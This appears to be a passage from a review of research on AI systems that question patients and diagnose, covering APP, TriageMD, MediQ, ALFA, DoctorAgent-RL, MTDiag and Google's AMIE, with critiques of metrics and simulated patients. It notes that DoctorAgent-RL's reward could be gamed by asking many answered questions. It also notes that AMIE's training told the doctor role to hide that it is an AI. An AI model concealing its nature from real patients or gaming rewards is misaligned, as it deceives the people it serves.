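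These percentages measure how closely the embeddings of the two disease names align, not how many diagnoses were correct. An embedding is a list of numbers that software produces to represent a name's meaning. Names that occur in similar texts can score high even when the diseases need opposite treatments, as hypothyroidism and hyperthyroidism do. The experts' scores deserve more weight because the experts judged whether a diagnosis was medically close.

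Much of APP's benefit may therefore come from the retrieved medical text rather than its choice of questions. Giving the plain model the same manual page and letting it choose its own questions would test this directly, but Zhu and colleagues report no such test. The experts' questionnaire also included an item on how well each system gathered information. Those results would have helped a little, but the paper doesn't report them.

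Wong and colleagues came closer to separating the two effects when they tested MedClarify on 469 cases with most of the information hidden. Its top-1 accuracy was 26.9 percentage points higher than that of a one-shot answer, but only 5.7 points higher than that of the same model asking follow-up questions without any scoring. Asking questions therefore accounted for about 21 points of the gain, while choosing them by calculation and MedClarify's more careful updating together accounted for the other 5.7.

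Saley, Gurnani and colleagues (2026), in *ProbMedTOD*, further separated questioning from diagnosis. Their system keeps its disease probabilities outside the language model in a Bayesian network, a map of how strongly each disease is linked to each symptom and risk factor. They scored it by mean reciprocal rank, which gives 1 if the right disease is listed first, 0.5 if second, a third if third, and so on. On lung cases from real hospital notes, the small model Qwen3 8B scored 0.49 alone, 0.53 when the network helped only to choose questions, and 0.60 when it also helped with the final diagnosis. Across two small models and two sets of cases, using the network to choose questions added 0.01 to 0.06, and using it for the diagnosis as well added a further 0.04 to 0.08. The gain from using it for the diagnosis was usually larger.

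In the same tests, retrieved text also had mixed effects. Passages from medical websites raised Qwen3 8B's score on the lung cases from 0.49 to 0.57, but lowered the larger Qwen3 32B's score on a set of synthetic cases from 0.61 to 0.51.

DeepSeek-v3 and Qwen-72B are now several generations old, and newer models seem to need this kind of help less. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 0.78 on the synthetic cases without the network and 0.76 with it. Saley and colleagues found that when the network's final list included the right disease, Gemini gained at most 0.05, because it would usually have found the disease anyway. When the list left it out, Gemini lost 0.23. APP's manual page could have the same effect on a strong model, which gains little from a good list of causes but can still be misled by an incomplete one.

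### Why falling entropy is weak evidence

Over the six rounds, the entropy of APP's disease list fell from 2.46 to 1.22, while the plain multi-turn model's fell only from 2.48 to 2.31. If the logarithms are base 2, APP's drop is equivalent to narrowing about five and a half equally likely diseases to just over two. The pattern was similar in the first version, where APP's entropy fell from 2.85 to 1.95 and the plain model's from 3.29 to 3.18. Zhu and colleagues list both reduced uncertainty and better accuracy as benefits in their abstract.

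Lower entropy is a benefit only if the model's confidence is justified, and the entropy is calculated from the model's own probability estimates. Unlike the plain model, APP also selects its questions to lower entropy, so comparing the two on entropy favours APP.

In APP's own results, entropy and diagnosis score were only loosely connected. At the start, APP's entropy was almost the same as the plain model's, but its diagnoses were already better. By the end, its entropy had halved, but its diagnosis score had risen by no more than 0.24 points.

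Entropy can change a great deal without affecting the diagnosis. Saley and colleagues found that their network was overconfident and corrected it with temperature scaling, which flattens a set of probabilities without changing their order. The best temperature for the synthetic cases was about 5, which turns a 90–10 split between two diseases into roughly 61–39 and raises its entropy from 0.47 to 0.97 bits. Top-k accuracy depends only on the order of the diseases, so it does not change. Sharpening the probabilities instead would make a system look far more certain without improving its diagnoses.

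Saley and colleagues also tried always asking the question with the highest expected information gain. This helped their smallest model, but Qwen3 8B's score fell from 0.49 to 0.45 on the lung cases and Qwen3 32B's fell from 0.61 to 0.51 on the synthetic ones, compared with letting the models choose their own questions. Saley and colleagues blame the method's short-sightedness, which Zhu and colleagues also acknowledge in APP.

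*Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (Ren, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) illustrates a confident wrong diagnosis. A patient reports stomach pain, nausea and a slight fever, and a model diagnoses appendicitis with a confidence of 98 out of 100. The patient then mentions watery diarrhoea, and the model changes its diagnosis to a urinary tract infection with a confidence of 95. The likely answer is gastroenteritis, which becomes clear once the patient says that family members fell ill after the same lunch. Ren and colleagues also compared 27 ways of estimating a model's confidence as it received more of each case. The results were unstable, and some methods that did well on two datasets did poorly on the third. With AMIE's real patients in Boston, uncertainty fell whether the diagnosis was right or wrong.

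Other papers report confidence in better ways. Wong and colleagues give the calibration error, the average gap between how confident a system is and how often it is right, which was 0.16 for MedClarify and 0.37 for the model asking unscored questions. *CLIMB* (2026), a benchmark for patients with several conditions at once, tracks both the entropy and the probability of the true answer across 336 consultations by GPT-5.6. A separate statistical model calculates both measures, so they don't depend on GPT-5.6's self-assessment. Zhu and colleagues could similarly use their existing data to report how much probability APP gave the reference diagnosis after each round.

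### Empathy on the page

Five lay readers also rated 20 cases, and APP's lead was much larger among them. They gave it 4.60 out of 5 for empathy, against 2.78 for the real doctors' dialogues. They rated how empathetic the conversation felt "to you", and the top score was for a model that "makes you feel understood and supported". But the readers had no symptoms and were reading someone else's conversation, so they could judge only whether the text sounded kind.

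The real doctors were also at a disadvantage. Messages in the labelled chats average about 19 Chinese characters, which leaves little room for sympathy, while Zhu and colleagues designed APP to sound friendly. The result shows that APP writes warmer messages than doctors typing short replies on a website. It doesn't show whether a worried person would feel better after talking to APP or tell it more.

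In the first version, GPT-4o rated the responses on a scale from 0 to 1, giving APP 0.66 for empathy and the doctors 0.50. GPT-4o had also written APP's English sentences, so it was rating its own writing. Even so, it scored the doctors slightly higher for directly answering patients' questions, 0.82 to 0.79. Replacing GPT-4o with human readers was a clear improvement.

Panels this small are normal in the field. *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care* (Yang, Ko and Woo, 2026) reviewed 71 studies and found that most panels had five members or fewer. It lists raters' subjectivity among the main limitations.

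### How much the numbers can bear

Zhu and colleagues report no confidence intervals, so readers can only guess how much of each difference is due to chance. If the gap between two systems varied from case to case with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, which is plausible on a scale from 0 to 5, the 95% margin of error over 100 cases would be about 0.29 points either way. APP's final lead of 0.42 with DeepSeek-v3 would be outside that margin, but its one-shot lead of 0.27 would be just inside, and both leads with Qwen-72B would be well inside. The estimate that two-thirds of the DeepSeek-v3 lead existed before questioning is therefore rough, and the apparent drop in the Qwen-72B lead could easily be noise.

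A larger sample of simulated patients would narrow the margin but wouldn't make the patients more realistic. According to *Think Like a Doctor* (2026), existing simulators mostly vary how patients communicate and what they remember, but real patients also describe symptoms vaguely and may leave out important details unless asked. Saley and colleagues tested how much a system's measured performance improves when patients give cleaner answers. Their standard simulated patient says no to anything the medical note doesn't mention. When they made the patient sometimes guess or express uncertainty, the network's benefit to Qwen3 4B on the synthetic cases dropped from 0.10 to 0.02.

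Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, compared simulated users with real people. They gave 1,298 people in Britain written medical scenarios, and three of the four groups consulted a chatbot about what might be wrong. People in those groups named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases. Language models playing the same role did so in 60.7% of cases, and they did well on different scenarios than people did.

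The gap would probably be smaller for APP, because APP names the disease itself, while the people in that study had to pick a condition out of the chatbot's suggestions and often failed to. But in 16 of the 30 transcripts that Bean and colleagues read closely, the person's first message gave only part of the necessary information, and the person mentioned further symptoms later in only seven of those. APP is meant to draw out such missing details, and a simulated patient with a well-organized profile is a poor test of whether it can.

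## Other ways of deciding what to ask a patient

APP calculates which question to ask next. Other researchers have written the questions in advance, let the model judge when it knows enough to stop, or trained the model to ask better questions without this calculation. These designs store medical knowledge in different places, so they fail in different ways.

### Following a flowchart

Wang, Gao and Gu (2022), in *Process-Aware Dialogue System With Clinical Guideline Knowledge*, extract from clinical guidelines both medical facts, which supply the content of the system's replies, and "process knowledge", which steers the conversation. Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *An Agent-Based Adaptive Medical Dialogue Service for Personalized Healthcare*, describe process knowledge as the potential course of a conversation, recorded as what each speaker intends or does. They combine it with a language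 model and a network of linked medical facts. Their system beat its competitors at generating medical dialogue, which is a different skill from diagnosing correctly.

TriageMD, described in *Multi-agent self-triage system with medical flowcharts* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025), follows a written path much more strictly. It uses 100 flowcharts from a 2011 family guide by the American Medical Association. The guide is a home reference book, so like the MSD Manual, it is not strictly a clinical guideline. The charts lead to advice on how urgently to seek care rather than a differential diagnosis.

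1. TriageMD asks for the person's age, sex and main concern.
2. A search finds the ten charts whose descriptions are closest to these details, and GPT-4o-mini picks one. If none fits, TriageMD advises the person to seek medical attention directly.
3. TriageMD asks the chart's first question. For abdominal pain, this is whether the person has had similar episodes that come and go.
4. GPT-4o-mini classifies the reply as on or off topic, answered or not, yes or no, and certain or uncertain. Only a certain yes or no moves the conversation to the next box. Otherwise TriageMD repeats the question or asks the person to confirm.
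5. The model rewords each box in friendly language until the chart ends in a recommendation.

The language model never decides what to ask. All the medical knowledge is in the charts, and Liu and colleagues did not train anything.

They tested the two difficult steps separately, on text written by other language models. TriageMD picked the right chart 84.7% of the time, and the search alone ranked it in the top three 95.3% of the time. TriageMD handled 99.1% of 37,200 replies acceptably. Stopping to check, which is sensible, counted as acceptable, so this figure is not the share of replies TriageMD understood. For vague answers, it was both certain and correct only 23% of the time.

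The 99.1% also applies to a single reply. If errors are independent, TriageMD has about a 93% chance of handling eight replies without a mistake. The chance falls to about 79% if it must also choose the right chart. It would probably do worse with real patients, because the models wrote the opening complaints from the charts' own names and descriptions, which makes them easy to match. TriageMD chose the right chart for 90.6% of the complaints written by GPT-4o and 79.6% of those written by Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, which tended to be more generic. Neither test checked whether the final advice was right for the patient.

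### Letting the model judge when it knows enough

In *MediQ*, Li, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) rely on the language model's own medical knowledge and focus on when it should ask questions. They took multiple-choice questions from medical exams and hid most of each patient's record. The model playing the doctor sees the patient's age, sex and main complaint, and the answer options, while a simulated patient has the rest of the record.

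The doctor model first writes an assessment that notes what is missing. It then gives reasons for and against answering now and rates its confidence on a five-point scale. It does this three times, and the software averages the ratings. If the average is below a threshold, the model asks one question, adds the reply to its notes and rates itself again. Otherwise it chooses an answer. The method involves no training, and Li and colleagues tuned only the threshold. They report the best result for each method, which slightly inflates the scores.

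Li and colleagues tested models that are now outdated, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but the results are still useful. When the models were given only the option of asking, most asked nothing in most cases, and accuracy fell by an average of 11.3% compared with answering immediately from the same information. GPT-3.5 scored 45.6% when it answered immediately, 42.2% with the option to ask, 50.2% with the confidence check, and 55.8% with the full record from the start. The 22.3% improvement that Li and colleagues highlight is relative to the version with only the option to ask. In the GPT-3.5 scores above, the gain over that version is eight percentage points.

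GPT-3.5 was less accurate when it asked questions than when it answered immediately. Many of its questions were repeats or asked for something the record did not contain. When Li and colleagues deleted the repeats and rewrote the conversation as a paragraph, accuracy rose by 5.7 points and passed the score for answering immediately. The answers had been useful, but the model was worse at reading a dialogue than a case summary. APP also rereads its whole conversation at every turn, so it could have the same problem.

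MediQ's task is easier than questioning a patient in a clinic because the model is given the answer options it has to distinguish between. MediQ also forces the model to answer eventually. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026) also lets the model defer the decision, which is often what a careful doctor would want from such a system.

### Training on better and worse questions

A model may ask at the right time but still ask a poor question. In *Aligning LLMs to Ask Good Questions*, Li, Mun and colleagues (2025) trained small models with ALFA, a method that breaks question quality into six attributes. Any question should be clear, focused, and answerable by the person hearing it. For example, "Do you have a family history of breast cancer?" is more focused than asking whether anyone in the family has been sick. A medical question should also be medically accurate, relevant to the diagnosis, and free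 of wording that pushes towards one disease.

Li and colleagues collected follow-up questions from r/AskDocs, an online health forum. A large model rewrote each question to be better or worse on one attribute at a time, and a judge model checked that the change had worked. Training then made the small models more likely to produce the better version of each pair. In the main version of ALFA, they trained a separate model for each attribute and merged them. The medical knowledge therefore comes from the small model and from the large model's rewrites. Li and colleagues define accuracy partly as agreement with guidelines, but ALFA doesn't retrieve any.

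They tested the models in MediQ's simulator on 302 new multiple-choice questions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for models with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters.

| Training | 3 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the standard model | 73.5 | 72.5 |
| Imitating people's questions | 79.0 | 85.1 |
| Pairs judged simply better or worse | 83.8 | 85.8 |
| Pairs for each of six attributes (ALFA) | 87.8 | 88.1 |

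Li and colleagues report that ALFA cut diagnostic errors by 56.6% with the larger model. Imitating people's questions had already achieved about four fifths of that cut. Splitting quality into six attributes raised the larger model's score by 2.3 points over the simple better-or-worse version. That is seven questions out of 302, which could easily be luck. The smaller model gained 4 points, so the attributes may help weaker models more. Removing the attribute against leading questions lowered the smaller model's score the most, to 81.8%.

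Another version of ALFA shows that a question's quality is hard to judge by reading it. GPT-4o rated this version's questions better than the standard model's in 98% of comparisons, but the version in the table, which won 65%, had higher diagnostic accuracy (87.8% against 84.4%). Li and colleagues point out that the simulated patients know only what someone on the forum had already asked about. Even an excellent new question therefore gets no answer, and a model can score worse for asking something the original questioner should have asked.

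### Rewarding whole consultations

ALFA compares single questions, whereas Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Doctor Agent with Proactive Consultation through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, reward a model for how a complete consultation turns out. Their system, DoctorAgent-RL, starts from Qwen2.5-7B, a small general model. It first imitates 1,000 real online consultations, to which another model has added the reasoning behind each question. It then practises on simulated patients, with a random limit of 2 to 10 turns. The training method runs several consultations with the same patient and makes the choices in the better ones more likely. The reward is:

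R = 5 × (F1 for diagnosis + F1 for treatment) + points for questions − penalties

F1 measures how many words the model's answer shares with the reference answer, on a scale from 0 to 1. The model gains 1 point for each question the simulated patient answers normally and loses 2 for each one the patient refuses to answer. It also loses 2 points for a badly formatted question and 5 for failing to give a diagnosis in time.

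Feng and colleagues chose word overlap so that the model could not game the score, but it is a crude measure of medical accuracy. "Bacterial gastroenteritis" gets half marks when the answer is "viral gastroenteritis", while "heart attack" gets none when the answer is "myocardial infarction", although the two terms mean the same thing. The scoring also rewards every answered question, whether or not the answer helps, though Feng and colleagues call this part of the reward "information acquisition efficiency". A model that gets nine questions answered and then gives a completely wrong diagnosis and treatment scores 9 points, while one that gets both exactly right after one question scores 11.

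*Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (2026) studies how the choice of reward changes what a model asks for and when it stops. It uses simple simulators in which the best strategy is known exactly, which makes such side effects easier to detect.

DoctorAgent-RL nevertheless scored best in its own test, with 53.9 out of 100 for diagnosis and advice, ahead of GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and several medical models. The 2,082 test cases came from the same kind of Chinese consultations as its training data, translated into English, and a language model did the scoring. The score fell by 6.5% without the practice on simulated patients and by 5.5% without the initial imitation of doctors. The version that had only imitated doctors asked the most questions of the three, so the gain from practice did not come simply from asking more questions.

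Feng and colleagues also tried the system on 20 real patients, which few groups in this area have done. It named the exact condition for 14 of them (70%). They say this bridges the gap between simulation and reality, but with so few patients the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 48% to 85%. They also report no result for a doctor or another model interviewing the same patients, so it is hard to tell whether 70% is good.

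### Required questions and unexpected complaints

A clinician who disagrees with TriageMD's advice can find and rewrite the flowchart box that led to it. With DoctorAgent-RL, a clinician can read the conversation and notice a missing question, but fixing the problem means retraining the model because there is no rule to correct.

The flowchart is less useful when the patient's problem doesn't match it. Liu and colleagues found that TriageMD often chose the wrong chart when an opening complaint mentioned related symptoms, such as chest pain and shortness of breath. The system can't detect this mistake later, and it accepts only yes-or-no answers. If a dizzy patient mentions a new blood pressure pill and the chart has no question about medicines, the remark has no effect.

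A freer model can follow up on the pill, but it may not ask about medicines at all. In the simulated consultations of *AIPatient Arena* (2026), the main gap in most models' histories was the failure to ask about past illnesses, which a one-line checklist would catch. The omission rate was 93% for GPT-5.5 and 66% for both Claude 4.6 Sonnet and the much older GPT-4o, so newer models don't automatically take a fuller history.

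The Chinese company Ping An faced a similar problem on its online consultation platform, where AI doctors question patients for more than ten hospital departments before a human doctor takes over. In *Prefix-Enhanced Large Language Models with Reused Training Data in Multi-Turn Medical Dialogue*, Ma, Yang and colleagues (2025) train one model on over 800,000 past dialogues. Instead of writing rules for each department, they then train a small add-on that shifts the model towards how that department's doctors talk. In gynaecology, the average rating rose from 3.58 to 3.80 out of 5. A language model gave the ratings, and each dialogue was scored only by its best reply, so a dialogue with several bad replies could still score well.

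Ma and colleagues admit that such ratings miss what they call "red line" errors, like asking a male patient about menstruation. They plan to address these with reinforcement learning, but for this particular error a written rule would be simpler and much more reliable.

*Decoupling Patient Personas and Clinical Workflows* (2026) combines the two approaches in a tree of questions, with mandatory items from guidelines and optional branches from real consultations. The system gives priority to the mandatory items, and a language model chooses the wording. The paper uses the tree to generate realistic dialogues rather than to interview patients, but the same structure could make a live system ask about past illnesses and still let it ask about the blood pressure pill.

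### How well newer models seek information

The MediQ scores from 2024 are a poor guide to how today's models behave. In *PSEBench* (2026), Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.5 models asked about one question per case across 1,362 cases that each lacked a necessary fact, clearly more than the earlier models that mostly asked nothing. Three models specialised for medicine almost never asked. But the task was sorting reports of patient safety incidents, where a single question can often supply the missing fact, whereas a patient with vague stomach discomfort may need to be asked ten.

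Models do worse when they have to work out how much information is missing. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 models on 20 difficult blood cancer cases in three rounds, from the first appointment to the final treatment plan. The models had to request each piece of clinical data before giving a diagnosis. The best, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 68.1% overall, and the average was 56.3%.

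The models obtained about 57% of the available data in each of the first two rounds but only 26% in the third, where they often left out the genetic results that determine treatment. Models that gathered more data tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.69), although stronger models may simply be better at both gathering data and diagnosing. When a model's first diagnosis was wrong or incomplete, the model still hadn't fully corrected it by the third round in 66% of cases. The models' written reasoning still met a published standard for good clinical reasoning 91% of the time, so a doctor reading it might not suspect that important results were missing.

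These were requests for data, not conversations with patients, and the cases were much harder than those in an ordinary clinic. Newer models generally did better, and stronger ones have come out since, so the best current models would probably score higher.

Models can also fail to ask when information is obviously missing. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) describes cutting off the second half of a patient's message. In one example, GPT-5.5 wrote a detailed three-month plan for postpartum depression without pointing out that important information might be missing. In another, Gemini 3.5 Flash identified the message as incomplete but answered anyway.

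### Scoring the questions themselves

Most of these tests score the final diagnosis, which a model can get right by luck. *MTDiag* (Chouayfati, Fichtl and colleagues, 2026) proposes scoring the questions as well. In its example, a patient has a three-week headache caused by giant cell arteritis, an inflammation of the arteries that can cause permanent blindness. One examiner asks about a tender scalp, jaw pain and changes in vision, and finds the disease. Another asks only about stress, screen time, water intake and family history, and diagnoses a tension headache.

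MTDiag links every symptom and question to a standard medical code, so software can compare what the examiner asked with what the disease typically causes. It then calculates several measures:

- The symptom elicitation score credits each question about a symptom of the disease. The weight runs from 1.0 for a symptom that every patient has to 0.1 for a very rare one.
- The reliability score credits a correct diagnosis only if the elicitation score is high enough, which excludes lucky guesses.
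- Anchoring bias means that all the questions concern one wrong disease, as with the second examiner.
- Premature closure means diagnosing before asking about enough of the necessary symptoms.
- A harm index separates directly harmful treatment, delayed care and missing advice. Mistaking giant cell arteritis for a tension headache counts as delayed care.

Unlike expected information gain, the elicitation score rewards asking about common symptoms even if they don't help to tell diseases apart. It may also give a doctor no credit for a good question, such as asking about fever and a stiff neck to rule out meningitis, if the patient turns out to have something else.

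MTDiag's simulated patients are more controlled than APP's. They can answer only with sentences that a model wrote in advance from the case record, so they can't invent symptoms. About 68,000 of the cases come from real emergency department visits and 415 from published case reports, but the other 1.3 million are synthetic. Each synthetic patient opens with a randomly chosen finding rather than with whatever bothers them most, so some first messages are odd. Chouayfati and colleagues have published the cases and the measures but have not yet scored any models with them, so they can't say how often a model's correct diagnosis is a lucky guess.

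## How AMIE was trained and how it composes a reply

Google's AMIE, like ALFA and DoctorAgent-RL, learned from examples how to question patients, and it doesn't use a formula or flowchart to pick its next question. Tu, Palepu and colleagues (2024) described the first version in *Towards Conversational Diagnostic AI*, a January preprint, and *Nature* published a revised account in April 2025. They built it by fine-tuning PaLM 2, an existing general language model, which means they trained it further on chosen examples. PaLM 2 dates from 2023 and is now several generations old. Karthikesalingam and Natarajan (2024) call the system experimental and "not a product" in Google's announcement, *AMIE*.

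### The training data

Tu and colleagues started with four kinds of existing material:

| Material | Amount | What AMIE practised |
|---|---|---|
| Questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam | 11,450, of which 191 had step-by-step reasoning by clinical experts | Choosing the right answer |
| Expert answers to health questions | 64 | Writing a full answer |
| Clinicians' summaries of intensive care notes | 65 | Summarising a note |
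| Transcripts of clinic visits in the United States | 98,919 | Writing what the doctor or patient says next |

The transcripts come from more than 1,000 clinicians over ten years and cover 51 specialties. AMIE trained on 89,027 of them, and the developers held back the rest to check the model. Experts wrote only 320 of the other training examples specifically to show good reasoning, answers or summaries.

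Tu and colleagues cite *Speech recognition for medical conversations* (Chiu, Tripathi and colleagues, 2017) for details of the recordings. Chiu, Tripathi and colleagues worked with about 90,000 of them. A device in the clinic recorded each visit with the patient's consent, and people typed up the audio. The average visit lasted ten minutes. Patients' voices were often faint, probably because the device was closer to the doctor. Many remarks made no sense in isolation, and the typists filled in short words even when they couldn't hear them.

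Tu and colleagues give two reasons why these transcripts were not enough. The transcripts cover 168 conditions and reasons for a visit, so they could give a model many examples of diabetes and asthma but none of most rare diseases. They are also noisy, with slang, sarcasm, interruptions, broken grammar and references that only the people in the room would understand.

The first reason is more convincing. Patients who type to a chatbot also use slang and leave things out, so AMIE has to learn to cope with some of that noise. In a later test with simulated patients, its accuracy fell most when the patient's English was poor. Tu and colleagues kept the transcripts in the training mix, but they report no version of AMIE trained on the transcripts without simulated dialogues, so it is unclear how much the simulated dialogues added.

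### One model in every role

The simulated dialogues come from self-play, in which copies of AMIE play everyone in the consultation. Tu and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Fu, Khot and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Language Model Negotiation with Self-Play and In-Context Learning from AI Feedback*. Two models bargained over a balloon, a third gave one of them advice, and a fourth judged whether they had reached a deal. The advised player then tried again. In one example, a seller who had first settled for $16 got $17.

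Tu and colleagues had to decide what the advice should improve, because a medical interview has no single score. Bargaining has an obvious score, the price, but Fu and colleagues found that players who pushed for a better price were more likely to end up with no deal.

They produced each dialogue, and then trained on it, as follows:

1. **Writing the case.** For each disease, a web search retrieves 60 passages, 20 each on typical patients, symptoms and treatment. PaLM 2 discards irrelevant ones. AMIE then writes a case with the patient's symptoms, history and questions, along with the true diagnosis and a plan.
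2. **Holding the consultation.** One copy of AMIE plays the patient, who has the case and must answer honestly. Another plays the doctor, who knows nothing about the patient and may ask at most two questions per message. A moderator ends the chat once the doctor has given a diagnosis and treatment plan and the patient has no more questions, or once somebody says goodbye.
3. **Criticising it.** A fourth copy reads the dialogue, already knowing the case and the true diagnosis, and suggests how the doctor could do better.
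4. **Trying again.** The doctor restarts the consultation with the same patient and can still see the earlier conversation. The developers ran this cycle of criticism and revision twice.
5. **Fine-tuning.** AMIE trains on the revised dialogues together with the existing material. The new version then plays all the roles for the next batch.

In the last step, AMIE learns by imitation to write the next message in a conversation, given the messages so far. It writes as the doctor in some examples and as the patient in others. DoctorAgent-RL, by contrast, learns from a numerical reward for each complete consultation.

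Each batch contained four dialogues for each of 613 common conditions and two for each of 4,617 less common ones, for a total of 11,686 dialogues on 5,230 conditions. The less common conditions account for 79% of the dialogues, which fixes the coverage problem but makes rare diseases look far more frequent than they are in a clinic. A model that learned its starting probabilities from these dialogues alone would overestimate how likely rare diseases are. The real transcripts counter this bias, but Tu and colleagues do not say how heavily they weighted each source.

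### What the critic caught and missed

The critic's instructions list four criteria. The doctor should be empathetic, professional and concise. They should not repeat questions or ask more than one or two at a time. Their messages should be accurate, flow naturally and not reveal that the doctor is an AI. Finally, they should ask enough to identify at least two likely diagnoses, then narrow these down towards the correct one and offer the right treatment.

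Tu and colleagues publish one example, which shows the method's strengths and weaknesses. The patient is a 55-year-old data entry clerk whose fingers have been numb and tingling for three months. In the first attempt, the doctor asks about weakness, neck pain, illnesses and medicines, then about her work and any swelling. The doctor names carpal tunnel syndrome, a trapped nerve at the wrist, as the likely cause and recommends a wrist splint, ibuprofen and a check of her workstation.

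The critic suggests reassuring the patient earlier and asking more specific questions. One clearly useful suggestion is to ask whether moving the neck changes the symptoms. A trapped nerve in the neck can also make fingers tingle, and this question checks for it better than asking about neck pain. The doctor asks it in the second attempt.

But the doctor also asks which fingers are weak before the patient has mentioned any weakness. The doctor knows about it only from the first attempt. The simulated patient seems to have made it up then, since the written case lists numbness, tingling and pain but no weakness. For a real patient this would be a leading question, a fault that ALFA's developers tried to train out of their models. If such questions survive the second revision, AMIE learns from them as examples of good practice.

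The critic also missed several problems:

- In the first attempt, the doctor asked more than two questions in one message, which the critic's own instructions advise against.
- Tu and colleagues point out that the plan should have centred on an in-person examination, to judge the severity and rule out more worrying causes.
- The patient had high blood pressure and took lisinopril for it. Ibuprofen can raise blood pressure and weaken that drug's effect, yet the doctor recommended it in both attempts.

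These misses are not surprising, because the same model plays both doctor and critic, and any gap in its knowledge of ibuprofen probably affects both roles. Giving the critic the true diagnosis helps it judge AMIE's diagnosis, but helps much less in judging the treatment. Karthikesalingam and Natarajan describe the training as a "virtuous continuous learning cycle", which is fair for the faults the critic can detect, but other faults can pass from one version of AMIE to the next.

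To check whether the criticism helped, Tu and colleagues had AMIE rate 1,142 dialogues before and after one round of revision. The revised dialogues scored higher on average on all four criteria. On conversations from the later trial with patient-actors, AMIE's ratings matched the specialists' consensus about as well as individual specialists' ratings did, which makes it less of a concern that the model was rating its own work.

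The bigger limitation is that none of the four criteria measured history-taking. They covered how well the doctor dealt with the patient's concerns, checked their understanding, showed empathy and looked after their welfare. So the test is decent evidence that the critic improved AMIE's manner, but it provides very little evidence about whether the critic improved its questions.

### Discarding missed diagnoses

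Because every case has a known diagnosis, software can check whether the doctor's list included it. Tu and colleagues used this check to remove dialogues in which AMIE failed to produce an accurate list. The figure of 11,686 appears to be the count before filtering, since it matches the number of dialogues generated. Tu and colleagues do not report how many remained.

It makes sense to filter out consultations that reached the wrong answer so that AMIE doesn't imitate them, but this removes the most dialogues for the diseases AMIE is worst at diagnosing, which are the ones it most needs to practise. Suppose AMIE succeeds in nine out of ten dialogues about asthma and two out of ten about a rare nerve disease. Filtering then removes most of the nerve disease examples, and those that remain are probably the easy cases.

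A correct diagnosis is especially weak evidence of good questions in a revised dialogue, because the doctor has already interviewed the same patient and received advice from a critic who knows the answer. The doctor could ask worse questions than before and still get the diagnosis right. A stricter filter would give the finished dialogue to a fresh copy of the model, without the earlier attempts or the advice, and keep the dialogue only if that copy could reach the diagnosis from the patient's answers.

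### Three steps before each reply

AMIE revises its first draft of each reply before sending it. For every message, the software calls the model at least three times in a row, and each later call uses the results of the earlier ones. Tu and colleagues call this a "chain-of-reasoning".

In this invented example, a patient writes that they have felt dizzy for a week, mostly when getting out of bed, and that they recently started a new blood pressure pill. AMIE's actual notes and wording could differ from those below.

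In step 1, AMIE summarises the symptoms the patient has and those they have ruled out, along with any relevant history. It writes a current differential diagnosis, lists what information is missing, and records its confidence and how urgent the case seems. Here it might rank a drop in blood pressure on standing first, because of the new pill, followed by positional vertigo, an inner-ear disorder in which certain head movements make the room seem to spin. The patient hasn't yet said whether they have fainted, whether rolling over in bed also makes them dizzy, or how old they are. AMIE's confidence is moderate, and the case isn't urgent unless the patient has fainted or has chest pain.

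In the second step, AMIE drafts a reply to the message, including questions to fill the gaps. It might explain that the pill could be responsible, then ask about fainting, rolling over in bed, and any blood pressure medication. If the patient had reported fainting with chest pain, AMIE would instead direct them to an emergency room. If it were already confident, it would present its list of possible diagnoses.

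**In step 3, AMIE revises the draft.** It checks the draft against the conversation for factual errors and repetition, and makes sure it is empathetic and clearly laid out. It would delete the question about blood pressure medicine, because the patient has already mentioned the pill. It might also add a sentence acknowledging that a week of dizziness is unpleasant.

The patient sees only the final version. Its question about fainting is mainly for safety, and its question about rolling over in bed helps distinguish between the two leading diagnoses.

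APP would have scored these questions by entropy, and might well have dropped the one about fainting if few patients with any of the listed diseases faint. AMIE can keep it because its first step considers urgency as well as missing information. But AMIE doesn't assign numbers to diseases or questions, so a doctor who disagrees with its choice has no calculation to check.

In the third step, AMIE looks for mistakes about the patient, such as writing "a month" when the patient said a week. It doesn't compare its medical advice with any outside source, so the step is a limited safety check. Tu and colleagues call the resulting reply "grounded", meaning only that it fits the conversation.

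Reviewing what is known before replying may help, as the confidence check in MediQ did. But Tu and colleagues do not compare AMIE with and without its three steps, so the steps' contribution is unknown.

### Designed for a chat window

The simulated dialogues averaged 21 turns, against 150 in the real clinic visits. Tu and colleagues attribute the difference to the instructions, which told the doctor and the moderator that this was a text chat. People talking face to face interrupt each other, say "uh-huh" and repeat themselves. At 150 turns in roughly ten minutes, somebody speaks about every four seconds. People don't type at that pace, so a system that copied it would be tiring to use. When AMIE trained on the real transcripts, it practised only on messages of at least 30 characters, which excludes most of the small acknowledgements.

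With 21 turns, the doctor gets about ten messages, including the ones that explain the diagnosis and the plan. At two questions per message, the doctor can ask perhaps 15 questions. That is enough for carpal tunnel syndrome, but barely enough for an older patient with several illnesses and a long list of medicines.

The simulated dialogues also varied much less in length than the real visits. The middle half of the simulated dialogues had 19 to 25 turns, compared with 75 to 196 for the real visits. Real visits vary partly because some problems take longer to sort out than others. The simulations gave AMIE little practice in recognising when a case needs a much longer interview.

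Requiring a diagnosis and a plan also suits a chat that has to finish in one sitting. Tu and colleagues say this ending may be unrealistic for some conditions, especially without a physical examination. The doctor in self-play could still recommend tests, but a dialogue that ended with "I can't tell from this conversation" would not satisfy the moderator or the filter. Every simulated patient had a disease, so AMIE had no simulated practice at reassuring someone who was well.

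The critic could reward only the qualities that the developers had listed, a limit that Tu and colleagues acknowledge. The list included empathy, concise messages and a correct diagnosis, but not noticing that a patient had misunderstood a question or no longer wanted to answer. The instruction to hide that the doctor was an AI would be deceptive in an ordinary clinic, but it made sense in a blinded trial, where patient-actors were not supposed to know whether they were chatting with AMIE or a physician.

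Most people use language models through text chat, so it is reasonable to train a system meant for text chat in that format. But AMIE was also tested in that format when it outscored primary care physicians on most measures. Those results are a much weaker guide to how it would do over the telephone or in a consulting room.
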